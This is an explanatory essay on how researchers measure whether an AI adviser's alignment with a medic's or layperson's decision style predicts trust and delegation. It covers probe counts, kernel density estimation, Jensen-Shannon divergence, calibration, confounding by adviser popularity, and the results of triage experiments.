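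Preliminary analyses by Cohn and colleagues suggested that 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario would be enough to measure decision style. The whole first study produced fewer responses than that. The second study used about 12 probes per attribute, which the team later judged too few, and the third cut each scenario to six probes.

With so few probes, the estimate of a medic's decision style is imprecise. Suppose each probe has a high and a low option, and a medic would choose the high one 80% of the time in the long run. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 16 percentage points with six probes, 12 with 12 probes, 7 with 30, and 6 with 50. With six probes, this medic has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the high option three times or fewer, and would then appear to have no preference or the opposite one.

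### Why the team gave up single-number targets

In the internal test between the first and second studies, where perfectly matched advisers scored only 0.3 to 0.5, the team summarized a person's answers as a single number, like an average, and used it as the target. The test used three other attributes, Maximization, Orthodoxy and Sacred Values, and set its probes in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines. When the team compared single-number targets with probability distributions, the distributions spread the scores over a wider range, and the team used distributions from then on.

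Cohn and colleagues don't give the arithmetic behind the bunching, but an invented example shows how bunching can arise. Suppose a medic picks the high option (value 1) on 60% of probes and the low option (value 0) on the rest, so the target is 0.6. If the score for each decision is 1 minus its distance from the target, a high choice scores 0.6 and a low choice scores 0.4. An adviser that reproduces the medic's pattern exactly will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An adviser that always picks the high option will average 0.6, the highest possible score, even though it imitates the medic less closely.

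A single number can still describe a decision style if the options have intermediate values. *Steerable Pluralism* treats the option closest in value to the target as correct. It restricts targets to levels that occur in its labelled data and excludes cases where all the options are equally close. But with only a high and a low option, targets of 0.6 and 1 would both require the high option every time.

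An average also hides how much a person's answers vary. A medic who always takes the middle course and one who alternates between the two extremes will both average 0.5. Cohn and colleagues argue that a distribution preserves this difference, so they treat the whole distribution of a person's scored answers as that person's profile on an attribute, and a set of such profiles as the decision style.

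### From a few answers to a curve

A profile based on six or twelve answers is a row of isolated points. To turn the points into a continuous distribution, the team used kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method that places a small smooth bump over each observation and adds the bumps together. For *n* answers with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the height of the curve at any point *x* is

f(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σ K((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

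where K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and *h* is its width. The curve is high where the answers cluster and low where there are none. The method doesn't require the researcher to assume an overall shape for the distribution in advance, which suits attributes on which some people may have two distinct habits.

The researcher has to choose the width of the bell-shaped bumps, and the choice matters a great deal when there are few answers. A medic's six answers might score 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0. With a width of 0.1, the curve is about 90 times as high at the top of the scale as in the middle, and the medic appears to have a strong habit with one exception. With a width of 0.3, it is only 2.4 times as high, and the medic appears to take the middle course fairly often, although none of the six answers was in the middle. Cohn and colleagues don't give the width in their description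 of the method.

Kernel density estimation is presented as a way to cope with the shortage of probes. It turns two sets of scattered points into two curves that can be compared, but it adds no information about the medic. If the six answers happened to be unusual for that person, the curve will be unrepresentative too.

### Comparing the two distributions

Cohn and colleagues built a curve for the adviser's decisions in the same way and compared it with the participant's by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P is the participant's distribution and Q is the adviser's, M is the average of the two, M(*x*) = ½(P(*x*) + Q(*x*)), and

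JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(*x*) log₂(P(*x*)/M(*x*)) + ½ Σ Q(*x*) log₂(Q(*x*)/M(*x*))

Each half is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of how badly one distribution serves as a substitute for another. If it were used to compare P with Q directly, the result would depend on which came first, and it would be infinite if the adviser never did something that the participant sometimes did. Comparing each with their average avoids both problems. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) uses the resulting measure as an alignment statistic for human and AI policies, and explains that logarithms to base 2 put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

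Suppose that alignment is 1 minus the divergence and, again, that every probe has a high and a low option. A participant picks the high option 80% of the time and the adviser picks it 70% of the time, so their average is 75% high and 25% low. The participant's divergence from that average is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) = 0.0101, and the adviser's is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) = 0.0092. The overall divergence is the mean of the two, 0.0097, so alignment is about 0.99.

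If the adviser has the opposite tendency and picks the high option only 20% of the time, the average is 50/50, and both halves of the calculation equal 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) = 0.278. The adviser favors the low option as strongly as the participant favors the high one, yet alignment is about 0.72, which sounds like a fairly good match.

The scale therefore compresses differences. The table extends the example to other advisers for the same participant. Its third column uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Its last column gives the share of probes on which the participant and adviser would make the same choice if their answers were independent.

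| Adviser picks the high option | 1 − divergence | 1 − distance | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 20% |

An adviser that flips a coin scores 0.93, so a score above 0.9 doesn't establish that an adviser shares the participant's priorities. Scores are most compressed near a perfect match because, for small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the gap between the two rates. Taking the square root of the divergence mostly undoes this. *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust* (2023) compares people's labels with models' label probabilities to study trust, and uses the square root in its analysis.

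Compression affects estimates of the link between alignment and trust. If trust changes linearly with the difference in choice rates, a straight line will fit the compressed scores poorly. Moving the adviser from 20% to 50% adds 0.21 to the score, while moving it from 50% to 80% adds only 0.07. A slope "per unit of alignment" also describes a change from 0 to 1, which few real pairs will span.

With only six probes, chance can blur the scores further. Suppose the participant and the adviser both have a true rate of 80%, but one picks the high option on all six probes and the other on four. Before smoothing, their alignment is 0.81 instead of 1, much closer to the 0.72 for opposite tendencies. This split would occur in about 13% of such pairs. Smoothing makes the curves overlap more, which reduces the effect of both chance differences and real ones.

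Of these advisers, the one that always picks the high option would agree with the participant most often (last column of the table), yet it scores below the coin-flipper. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each party picks each option, regardless of which probes they pick it on. With ten probes, participant and adviser might each pick the low option twice, but on different probes. They would then disagree on four of the ten and still have a divergence of zero. People may consider this close alignment if they judge an adviser by its general priorities, but they may not if they remember the four disagreements.

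### Scoring against a reference population

All the methods so far start from the value researchers assign to each option. After the third study, Cohn and colleagues concluded that this was a weak point, especially for Quality of Life. Fixed values from experts may reflect the experts' biases, and using them means counting every high choice as equally informative. But when nearly everyone picks the high option on a probe, researchers learn little about a person who also picks it and a good deal about one who doesn't.

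Their later method, which they call calibration, uses data to estimate how much each choice reveals about the attribute. A reference group of people completes simplified trade-off tasks and the more realistic triage probes. The researchers use the group's answers to estimate how likely a person with a given level of the attribute is to make each choice on each probe. A new participant then answers the same probes, and the researchers infer the level that best fits those answers. They can do the same with an AI adviser, which puts both profiles on one scale.

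An invented example with two probes shows how this differs from adding up fixed scores. Suppose half of the reference group is high on an attribute and half is low, and the two halves choose the high option at these rates.

| | High group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 95% | 80% |
| Probe B | 60% | 10% |

One medic picks the high option on A and the low option on B, and another does the reverse. Fixed scoring gives both one out of two. Under calibration, the first medic's answers have a probability of 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for someone in the high group and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for someone in the low group. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this medic is high on the attribute is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.72), or 35%. For the second medic, the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, so the chance is 60%.

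Calibration extracts more information from each answer, which helps when there are only six answers. But the result depends on the reference group. If the group consists of civilian paramedics, and army medics read a probe differently because of their training, the method will measure the army medics inaccurately. An adviser may also produce patterns of choices that no person in the group showed. The simplified tasks that anchor the scale also need their own scoring rule, so someone still has to judge what counts as high.

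Cohn and colleagues say the calibrated profiles were more accurate. Nobody can check this directly, because a medic's true profile can't be observed. Their evidence is that the calibrated profiles predicted trust and delegation better when they rescored the third study. They had already seen those data, so the method still needs a test on new participants with the scoring fixed beforehand.

### The simplest score

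A researcher can avoid curves and reference groups by checking only whether the adviser and participant made the same choice. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, did this in a pilot for the same programme with 263 people who had no medical training. They describe this idea of alignment as "did the agent do as I do", and scored it 1 if the adviser made the same decision as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one.

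The researchers wrote four matched pairs of scenarios so that participants wouldn't recognise a case they had just answered. A participant decided the first scenario of a pair and then saw an adviser's decision on the second. In one pair, the first option in both scenarios was a child whose quality of life would improve with treatment, but the injury, its cause and the child's sex differed. A participant who chose to treat the child in the first scenario and saw the adviser do the same in the second got an alignment score of 1.

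This score is easy to explain, needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution, and uses the whole range from 0 to 1. It also doesn't require the researcher to correctly identify the attribute behind a choice. If a participant chose the child for being young and not for the expected quality of life, an adviser that also chose the child would still match the participant. However, the score can't be used to explain the match or predict what would happen with two adult casualties.

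A single comparison is also crude, since it treats a participant who barely preferred one option like one who was certain. Averaging over several probes gives a finer measure. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) uses this method for three target decision-makers with different tolerances for risk. It scores each of a model's choices 1 or 0 and divides the total by the number of probes, so six probes allow seven possible scores. Unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, this average penalises an adviser that chooses each option as often as the target does but in different cases.

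The score compares a participant's choice in one scenario of a matched pair with the adviser's choice in the other, so it is correct only if the participant would have made the corresponding choice in the second scenario too.

### Whether an attribute is stable enough to be a target

All these measures assume that a person's answers today help predict the same person's answers later. Cohn and colleagues treat the attributes as stable psychological traits, but allow for changes in behaviour. In their example, a medic who places a high priority on saving the most lives begins with the survivable casualties and turns to the critical ones once enough people are safe. They hold that the medic's underlying priority stays the same throughout. This view is reasonable but hard to test, because both steady and shifting behaviour can fit the same trait. Their three studies didn't follow individuals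 over time, which they list as a future direction.

Better evidence comes from research on which patient should receive a scarce kidney, another medical choice with no agreed answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked two groups of laypeople, one of 30 and one of 82, to choose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six recurring pairs that the researchers disguised by changing the order of the patients and their features. In the larger study, when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. When participants disagreed about a pair, individuals departed from their usual answer in about 10–18% of cases on average across the two studies.

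In one of the contested pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and could work more hours. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient, and individuals stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time. Accidental clicks don't explain much of this inconsistency. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

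Researchers write triage probes to be contested, so a participant may answer the same probe differently on different occasions. Suppose a participant gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent. If asked twice, they will give different answers 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Under a same-or-opposite score with matched pairs, an adviser labelled "aligned" would match the participant's current choice only 76% of the time, and one labelled "misaligned" would match it 24% of the time. The real difference between the advisers would be about half as large as the labels imply, even if both were perfectly scripted.

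A person's answers can change even when the underlying attribute doesn't. A medic with a steady 80/20 tendency will sometimes answer the same probe differently, which a distribution can represent but a single answer can't. A distributional target therefore depends on whether the tendency itself drifts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examined both changes in answers and drift in a larger kidney study, using 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On the repeated pairs, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients' features supported different choices. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and tested how well the models from different sessions agreed on new cases. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak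 (−0.12).

The averages hide large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability. There were 147 people in the steadier half on both and 153 in the less steady half on both, while 55 changed their answers a lot but had fairly consistent models. Because the split is relative, these counts don't show how many people are too unstable to measure. Stability also matters for aligning an AI with a person. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate in predicting that person's other choices was 16 percentage points higher for those less steady on both measures than for those steadier on both.

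These were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days. Trained medics may be more consistent, or the pressure of real triage may make them less so. McVay and colleagues, who evaluate the programme, report that scores on attribute probes predicted what participants later did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. Their presentation doesn't say how large these effects were. The result suggests that an attribute measured with a short probe can carry over to more realistic behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the attribute would be the same a month later.

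A noisy profile may be enough for a single session, because it has to hold only until the participant has rated the advisers. The experimenter can also reduce the noise by repeating probes and measuring shortly before the rating. A system that makes decisions for a commander over months needs a profile that holds for longer and a rule for updating it. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. These participants may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better target, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make the later answers better. Their choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

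## How the experiment isolates the effect of alignment

Researchers can compute an alignment score for a participant and an adviser once they have profiled both. To learn whether alignment affects trust, they also have to rule out everything else about the pairing that could explain the participant's rating.

### One session

The triage studies by Cohn and colleagues and by McVay and colleagues used roughly the same procedure. A medic first answered probes, and her answers determined her profile. In McVay and colleagues' study, the researchers then chose two targets for the AI, the most aligned with her profile and the least aligned.

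The medic next sees the decisions of an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned decision-maker. In the third study by Cohn and colleagues, participants also saw the options each adviser had turned down. The medic can infer little about an adviser's priorities from which casualty it treats first unless she knows who had to wait. After each block of decisions, she rates her trust in the decision-maker and her willingness to delegate to it. McVay and colleagues also made participants choose between the aligned adviser and the baseline.

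Measuring the medic's style before she sees any adviser is safer. If she first watched an adviser treat the most survivable patients, she might copy it, and the alignment score would partly reflect the adviser's influence on her. Measuring first has a smaller drawback, which is that after committing to a series of choices, she may judge other people's choices against her own more strictly than she normally would. Matched scenarios, like the pairs in the pilot by Smith and colleagues, may reduce this effect.

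### What randomisation can and cannot do

Researchers can randomise most details of how advisers are presented. Park and colleagues called their three advisers Blue, Green and Pink, and randomly assigned the colours for each participant. They also shuffled the order of the dilemmas and the position of the replies on the screen. A preference for blue, or for whichever reply comes first, therefore can't favour one kind of adviser on average.

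Random order doesn't stop one adviser from affecting how a participant judges the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyse a similar problem in trials of risk scores for judges. In a trial in Wisconsin, a single judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. The usual analysis assumes that showing a score in one case leaves the judge's decisions in other cases unchanged. Raji and Liu argue that judges like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score only some of the time may ignore it throughout. The trial would then underestimate the effect of always showing the score.

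A triage medic who has just seen an adviser pass over a survivable patient may rate the next, more like-minded adviser higher than if she had rated it first. Randomising the order spreads this contrast effect evenly across the advisers, but the difference between their ratings still includes it. Researchers can check for the effect by analysing only each participant's first rating.

The effect of alignment is harder to isolate because alignment depends on both the adviser and the medic's own decision style, and researchers can randomly assign only the adviser. Random assignment makes the people who see adviser H comparable to those who see adviser L, but it doesn't make aligned pairings comparable to misaligned ones, because the aligned ones include more of whichever adviser suits the majority.

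### How popularity can look like alignment

Cohn and colleagues hid who the decision-makers were and gave all participants the same scenarios. They conclude that any variation in trust "could be attributed to alignment" and not to the content of the scenarios or familiarity with a system. Their precautions deal with those two alternatives, but trust could also vary because some participants may rate everyone more generously than others do, or because some advisers may appeal to nearly everyone.

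An adviser's general appeal can create a gap between matched and mismatched pairs even when alignment has no effect. In an invented example, 80 of 100 people share adviser H's style and 20 share adviser L's. Everyone rates H a 4 and L a 3, regardless of their own style. The matched pairs average (80 × 4 + 20 × 3)/100 = 3.8, and the mismatched pairs average (80 × 3 + 20 × 4)/100 = 3.2. The gap of 0.6 arises entirely because H is more popular and most people share H's style.

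Randomly assigning each person to one adviser wouldn't help. If 40 H-style and 10 L-style people saw each adviser, the average ratings would still be 3.8 and 3.2. Comparing each person's two ratings wouldn't help either, because 80 people rate the matched adviser one point higher and 20 rate it one point lower. The average difference is again 0.6, with a standard error of only 0.08. In a routine significance test, this would look like a strong effect of alignment.

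If a share *p* of the participants has the popular adviser's style and everyone rates that adviser *d* points higher, the spurious gap is (2*p* − 1)*d*. It disappears when the two styles are equally common. If most participants share the other adviser's style, the gap is negative and can hide a real effect.

This could easily happen in triage. An adviser that gives high priority to Volume of Life saves more people, which may impress even a medic who would have treated the worst wound first. If most medics in the sample also put saving the most lives first, the popular adviser will usually also be the one aligned with the medic judging it.

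### The model that separates the two

The remedy is to estimate each adviser's general appeal along with the effect of alignment. For participant *i* and adviser *j*, the model is

ratingᵢⱼ = participantᵢ + adviserⱼ + β × alignmentᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

The participant term captures how generously a person rates advisers overall, and the adviser term captures how highly people in general rate an adviser. The effect of interest, β, is the change in rating when alignment goes from 0 to 1 and the participant and adviser terms stay the same.

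With two advisers, subtracting each participant's rating of L from their rating of H removes the participant term. The difference is H's extra popularity plus β for H-style people, and H's extra popularity minus β for L-style people. In the example, both differences are 1, so H's extra popularity is 1 and β is 0.

Now suppose a match adds half a point. H-style people rate H 4.5 and L 3, a difference of 1.5. L-style people rate H 4 and L 3.5, a difference of 0.5. Half the distance between 1.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, the true effect. The raw averages would be 4.3 for matched pairs and 3.2 for mismatched ones, a gap of 1.1, which is more than twice the true effect.

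Estimating β requires participants of both styles, and the size of the smaller group limits the precision. If ratings vary equally in the two groups, a sample split 80 to 20 must be 56% larger than an evenly split one to estimate β as precisely, and a sample split 95 to 5 must be more than five times as large. If all participants share one style, no analysis can separate alignment from popularity. Screening volunteers and recruiting more people with the rarer style before the main experiment is therefore worthwhile.

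An adviser's appeal may also vary between scenarios, because participants react to the particular decisions they see. If it does, the model must include a separate term for each adviser in each scenario.

Even with the adviser term, participants' styles are not randomly assigned. Suppose that medics who put saving the most lives first also tend to be more experienced, and that experienced medics mark down the low adviser for what they see as a clinical error. The difference between their two ratings will be larger than other medics', and the model's estimate of the alignment effect will include the excess. If the researchers have recorded experience, they can let the advisers' appeal vary with it, but they can't do this for characteristics they haven't measured.

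The published accounts of the triage work don't show whether the analysts included an adviser term. Cohn and colleagues say they used linear mixed-effects models, which can include both participant and adviser terms, but they don't list the terms. McVay and colleagues' slides give the coefficient for alignment and the number of ratings, which works out at three per person for single attributes and four for combined ones. Repeated ratings make a participant term possible, but the slides don't list the terms either. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of the reported link between alignment and ratings is due to some advisers being more popular overall. A small table of mean ratings, broken down by adviser and by participants' own style, would mostly answer this.

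### Fixed prototypes or advisers built for each person

Researchers can show everyone the same few prototypes or build new advisers around each participant. Prototypes make popularity easy to estimate, because the same adviser is aligned for some people and misaligned for others. But a participant in the middle of the scale may have no close match among them, so the alignment scores may cover only part of the range.

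Building an adviser around each person can give every participant a close match. But if each adviser is unique, only one person rates it, and the researcher can't separate its general appeal from its appeal to that person. The researcher can then use the adviser's position on the attribute in place of an adviser term, assuming that advisers with similar priorities are about equally popular.

McVay and colleagues' procedure falls between the two, since it picks the most and least aligned targets for each participant. If most participants lean the same way, it will tend to pick similar aligned targets for them, and the popularity problem returns.

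Park and colleagues also defined their advisers by each participant's values, but built them from prewritten replies. Each dilemma had four replies, one for each combination of two possible decisions and two values that could justify them. In one dilemma, the user must choose between going to a friend's party and preparing for a presentation at work. One reply recommends staying home, on the grounds that caring for the friend also means not overextending oneself. This reply has the right reasons but the wrong decision for a participant who puts benevolence above achievement, and the reverse is true for a participant with the opposite priorities.

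The sample leaned towards values such as benevolence, so on that dilemma most participants probably saw this reply in the same role, as advice from the adviser that shared their reasons. If the reply happened to be unusually sensible or well written, its appeal would look like a preference for advisers that share a person's reasons. Park and colleagues compared each participant's choices among the three advisers, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. They report that the preference was stronger on dilemmas involving the values the sample leaned towards. A popular reply could produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in how people treat those values. Because the same reply appears in different roles for different participants, a model of the choices with a term for each reply could help distinguish the two explanations.

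Another solution is yoking, an older technique from psychology, in which each participant sees the adviser built for them and one built for a randomly chosen other participant. Every adviser then appears once with its owner and once with somebody else, so popularity cancels out. In the example of 100 people, both sets would contain 80 copies of H and 20 of L, and both would average 3.8. The drawback is a weaker contrast, because about 68% of the borrowed advisers would match their new participant by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). The gap between the two sets would therefore show only about a third of the true effect. Using each pair's actual alignment score instead of the labels "own" and "borrowed" recovers the size of the effect but not all the lost precision.

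### Hiding or stating that the adviser is an AI

Park and colleagues told participants that the advisers were AI systems, while the triage teams hid this. Either choice can give a fair comparison, because it applies to every adviser in a session. A general dislike of machines would lower all the ratings but leave the gap between aligned and misaligned advisers intact, unless it pushed most ratings to the bottom of the scale.

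The label can still change the effect of alignment. People who don't believe that a machine can have priorities may pay less attention to whether it shares theirs. Hiding the label avoids this but makes the experiment less realistic. To test whether the label matters, a researcher can randomly tell half the participants that the adviser is an AI and half that it is a person, then compare β in the two groups. Some participants will be told something false, unless the researcher has real human decisions that match the AI's.

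Withholding who made a decision is milder than giving false information about it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 27 of the 56 participants believed they were judging an AI's answers when they were reading the correct answers from a dataset. This gave the researchers a comparison without AI errors. Experimental economists are stricter about such methods. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, covers studies from neighbouring fields only if they meet standards that include "no deception".

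Researchers owe a debriefing to participants who judged advisers without being told that the decisions came from an AI. It should include this fact, the reason for hiding it, and a chance for participants to withdraw their data. According to Pathfinder International, the researchers in the UK trial waited to debrief the medics until they had answered the delegation question.

Debriefing is hard to time when participants know one another. A medic who is debriefed on Monday may tell colleagues in the same unit who take part on Tuesday, and their ratings would no longer be blind. Researchers can ask people to keep quiet, or debrief the whole unit at the end. The second option is more secure, but it leaves the first participants with a false impression for longer.

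### Ratings, reliance, delegation and opting out

A trust rating may not predict what a participant does, although it is quick to collect and a participant can give one for every adviser. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) cites earlier evidence that self-reported trust is an unreliable guide to trusting behaviour, and records behaviour in two ways. The researchers counted how often participants' final answers agreed with the AI's prediction when it was visible, and how often participants handed the decision to the AI when its prediction was hidden.

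In an experiment on alignment, agreement with the adviser is a poor measure of the advice's influence. An aligned adviser mostly recommends what the participant would have done anyway, so the two will usually agree even if the participant ignores the advice. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice influenced the person. An experiment can detect influence by recording the participant's answer before showing the advice, but only when the adviser disagrees with that answer.

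Suppose an aligned adviser agrees with a participant's first answer on five of six probes, and a misaligned adviser agrees on one. When an adviser disagrees, the participant switches to that adviser's answer a fifth of the time, on average, whichever adviser it is. The participant's final answers then agree with the aligned adviser on an average of 5.2 probes and with the misaligned one on 2. But the participant switches answers more often for the misaligned adviser, an average of 1 time compared with 0.2 for the aligned one. Neither count measures the effect of alignment on reliance, because the participant is equally willing to follow both advisers. The rate of switching after a disagreement does measure it, but the aligned adviser provides only one disagreement for estimating that rate.

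Delegating before seeing the recommendation avoids this difficulty, because the participant can't simply approve an answer that looks right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues treat handing over a task unseen and adopting a visible suggestion as separate decisions, and study both in the same users. The triage experiments are closer to handing over a task unseen, because participants haven't seen the decisions they would be handing over.

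The wording of the delegation question also affects the answer. If medics must choose between an aligned adviser and a baseline, those who would refuse both are counted as choosing one. Park and colleagues let participants choose "None of them" when asked about using the advisers for new tasks. On the same six tasks, participants did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

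Letting participants decline every adviser can bias the comparison between advisers, because the people who refuse may be unusual. Park and colleagues left refusals out of this comparison, which left 93 of the 121 participants for the question about letting an adviser act. When the task was drafting a reply to a friend, the third of participants with the strongest value preferences declined all the advisers in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. The comparison of advisers for drafting therefore gave more weight to people who cared less about a match on values. For letting an adviser act, the link between strong value preferences and refusal was not statistically reliable. Researchers can keep everyone in the analysis by treating "none" as a fourth option in the model.

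Chiatti and colleagues directly compared trust with intended delegation. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos and inspected a response presented as coming from an AI. They rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output, or delegate fully.

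When a participant's trust was one point above that person's own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times greater. The researchers separated this within-person change from differences between people, so the figure doesn't simply reflect more trusting people delegating more. Yet participants kept control in 79% of the trials in which they rated their trust 3 or 4, and even at the top rating they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials. A change in trust can therefore predict a change in delegation even when most people who trust the system still want to check it. Checking clearly made sense here because the answers could be right or wrong. In a contested triage case, a medic can check the facts but has no correct answer to check the priorities against.

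Delegation can also depend on the task in ways that trust ratings don't capture. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought an AI was more accurate delegated more to it. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated often and had less room to delegate more. An alignment effect could be hard to detect in such tasks for the same reason. Irlenbusch adds that people may delegate to shift blame, so handing over a decision isn't always a sign of trust. A medic might let an adviser choose between two casualties because she doesn't want to be held responsible for the choice.

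All the delegation measures in the triage studies and in Park and colleagues' experiment record what people say they would do. Chiatti and colleagues propose using a computer log to record how people actually delegate, including how much of the task they hand over, what they check afterwards and whether they take back control. They haven't yet tested the method. In a triage simulation, the log could show that a medic let the adviser rank six casualties, checked the two worst and reversed one decision, while a yes-or-no question would record only that the medic delegated.

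## What alignment did to trust and delegation in the triage experiments

The first structured test of DARPA's hypothesis, which Cohn and colleagues call their dry run, found no significant link between alignment score and participants' trust for either Volume of Life or Quality of Life. The 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, worked through triage scenarios as text and in virtual reality. They rated advisers tuned to 14 to 16 different targets.

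The dry run had 32 participants, a small sample for detecting an effect of the size that later studies suggest. McVay and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.22 between alignment and trust. A study needs about 160 independent ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. If each participant in the dry run gave four ratings, the team had 128 and would have missed a real effect of that size about 30% of the time.

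The advisers probably made the effect harder to detect. A correlation shrinks when either variable has a narrow spread, and Cohn and colleagues report that alignment scores varied more in their next study than in their earlier work. If the spread in the dry run was half what it should have been, a true correlation of 0.22 would have appeared as about 0.11, and a study with 128 ratings would have detected it only a quarter of the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but better evidence against a very strong effect, because even with the narrower spread the study would have detected a true correlation of 0.5 about nine times in ten.

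### The redesign

Cohn and colleagues concluded that the design was at fault and changed several parts of it at once for the third study. They cut each scenario to six probes, displayed an estimate of injury severity, and showed the options each adviser had turned down. The advisers now differed more clearly from the baseline. The team also tried a new way of building probability distributions from a few answers.

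This time, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate in the Volume of Life scenarios, but the link remained weak or inconsistent in the Quality of Life scenarios.

The severity estimate shown on screen could explain this pattern. It was based on the Trauma and Injury Severity Score, a standard method for estimating a trauma patient's chance of survival, which is what matters for Volume of Life. It gives much less information about how well a survivor will walk, work or think afterwards, which is what matters for Quality of Life. Participants may have recognised a like-minded adviser more easily in Volume of Life scenarios because they could see what the adviser was trading off. If so, the result applies mainly to cases where the trade-off is clear to the medic.

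Cutting the probes could also have had an effect beyond that of shortening the session. The six that remained were the ones used in the delegation phase, when participants judged the advisers, so a participant's profile and her view of the advisers would have come from the same few cases. She might have trusted an adviser because it agreed with her about the casualty with the chest wound, without forming any impression of its general priorities. In the dry run, the profile drew on a wider range of cases, with about 12 probes per attribute.

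Because the third study made all five changes at once, it can only show that the whole package worked. Testing every combination of the changes would take 32 versions of the experiment, and no team could recruit enough medics for that. But a smaller design could answer the most useful questions. Researchers could show the severity estimate to a random half of participants, then show the rejected options to a random half of each group. The resulting four groups would be enough to estimate the effect of each of these two changes.

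The contrast between the two attributes is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the slope linking alignment to trust was 0.30 for Volume of Life and 0.15 for Quality of Life, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the first would be significant. But their difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.17 if the two estimates were independent, so the slopes could easily be equal. The researchers would have to test the difference directly to conclude that alignment matters for one attribute and not for the other.

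### Rescoring the same data

The team suspected that the experts' fixed values had hidden an effect for Quality of Life, so it recalculated the third study's alignment scores using calibration against a reference group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

There are reasonable grounds for believing this result. Noisy scores weaken correlations. If the true correlation between alignment and trust is 0.25, but only 30% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences in alignment, the observed correlation will be about 0.14. Better measurement would make the effect easier to detect. Calibration, as Cohn and colleagues describe it, also uses people's triage choices but not their trust ratings, so the team couldn't have fitted the scores directly to the outcome it hoped to see. The team also published the dry run and the original scoring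 alongside the new one, so readers can see the order of events.

The team looked for a better score because the first one had failed for Quality of Life, and if calibration had failed too, it would have had reason to try a third. If alignment has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold will still come out significant 5% of the time. The chance of at least one significant result rises to as much as 9.75% with two attempts and as much as 23% with five. The true figures would be lower, because different scores for the same answers tend to agree. Cohn and colleagues describe only one extra attempt, which is a modest problem.

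The link for Volume of Life therefore deserves more confidence than the link for Quality of Life. It appeared under the original scoring and remained after the scoring changed. The link for Quality of Life depends on a method chosen after the team had seen the data, so it remains a hypothesis until new participants confirm it. The team could do a first check without new participants by applying calibration to the dry run, which tested the same two attributes on a different set of 32 people. This would work at least for any probes that carried over, but the check would be imperfect because those participants saw no severity estimates and may have read the probes differently.

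### Matching choices among laypeople

Smith and colleagues avoided the scoring problem with their simple same-or-opposite score. They recruited 263 lay participants, 218 on Reddit and 45 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They scripted the advisers' choices and randomly assigned each participant to see the explanations on screen, to be able to open them with a button, or to get no explanations. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each adviser on a five-point scale.

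Trust was higher when the choices matched, with a correlation of 0.22 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.15 in the Reddit sample. The reported significance levels match those from treating each participant's eight ratings as independent. Ratings from one person are rarely independent, so a regression that allows for differences between participants and between scenarios is better evidence. In that model, a match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 1.1 to 3.3, so the effect could be slight or substantial.

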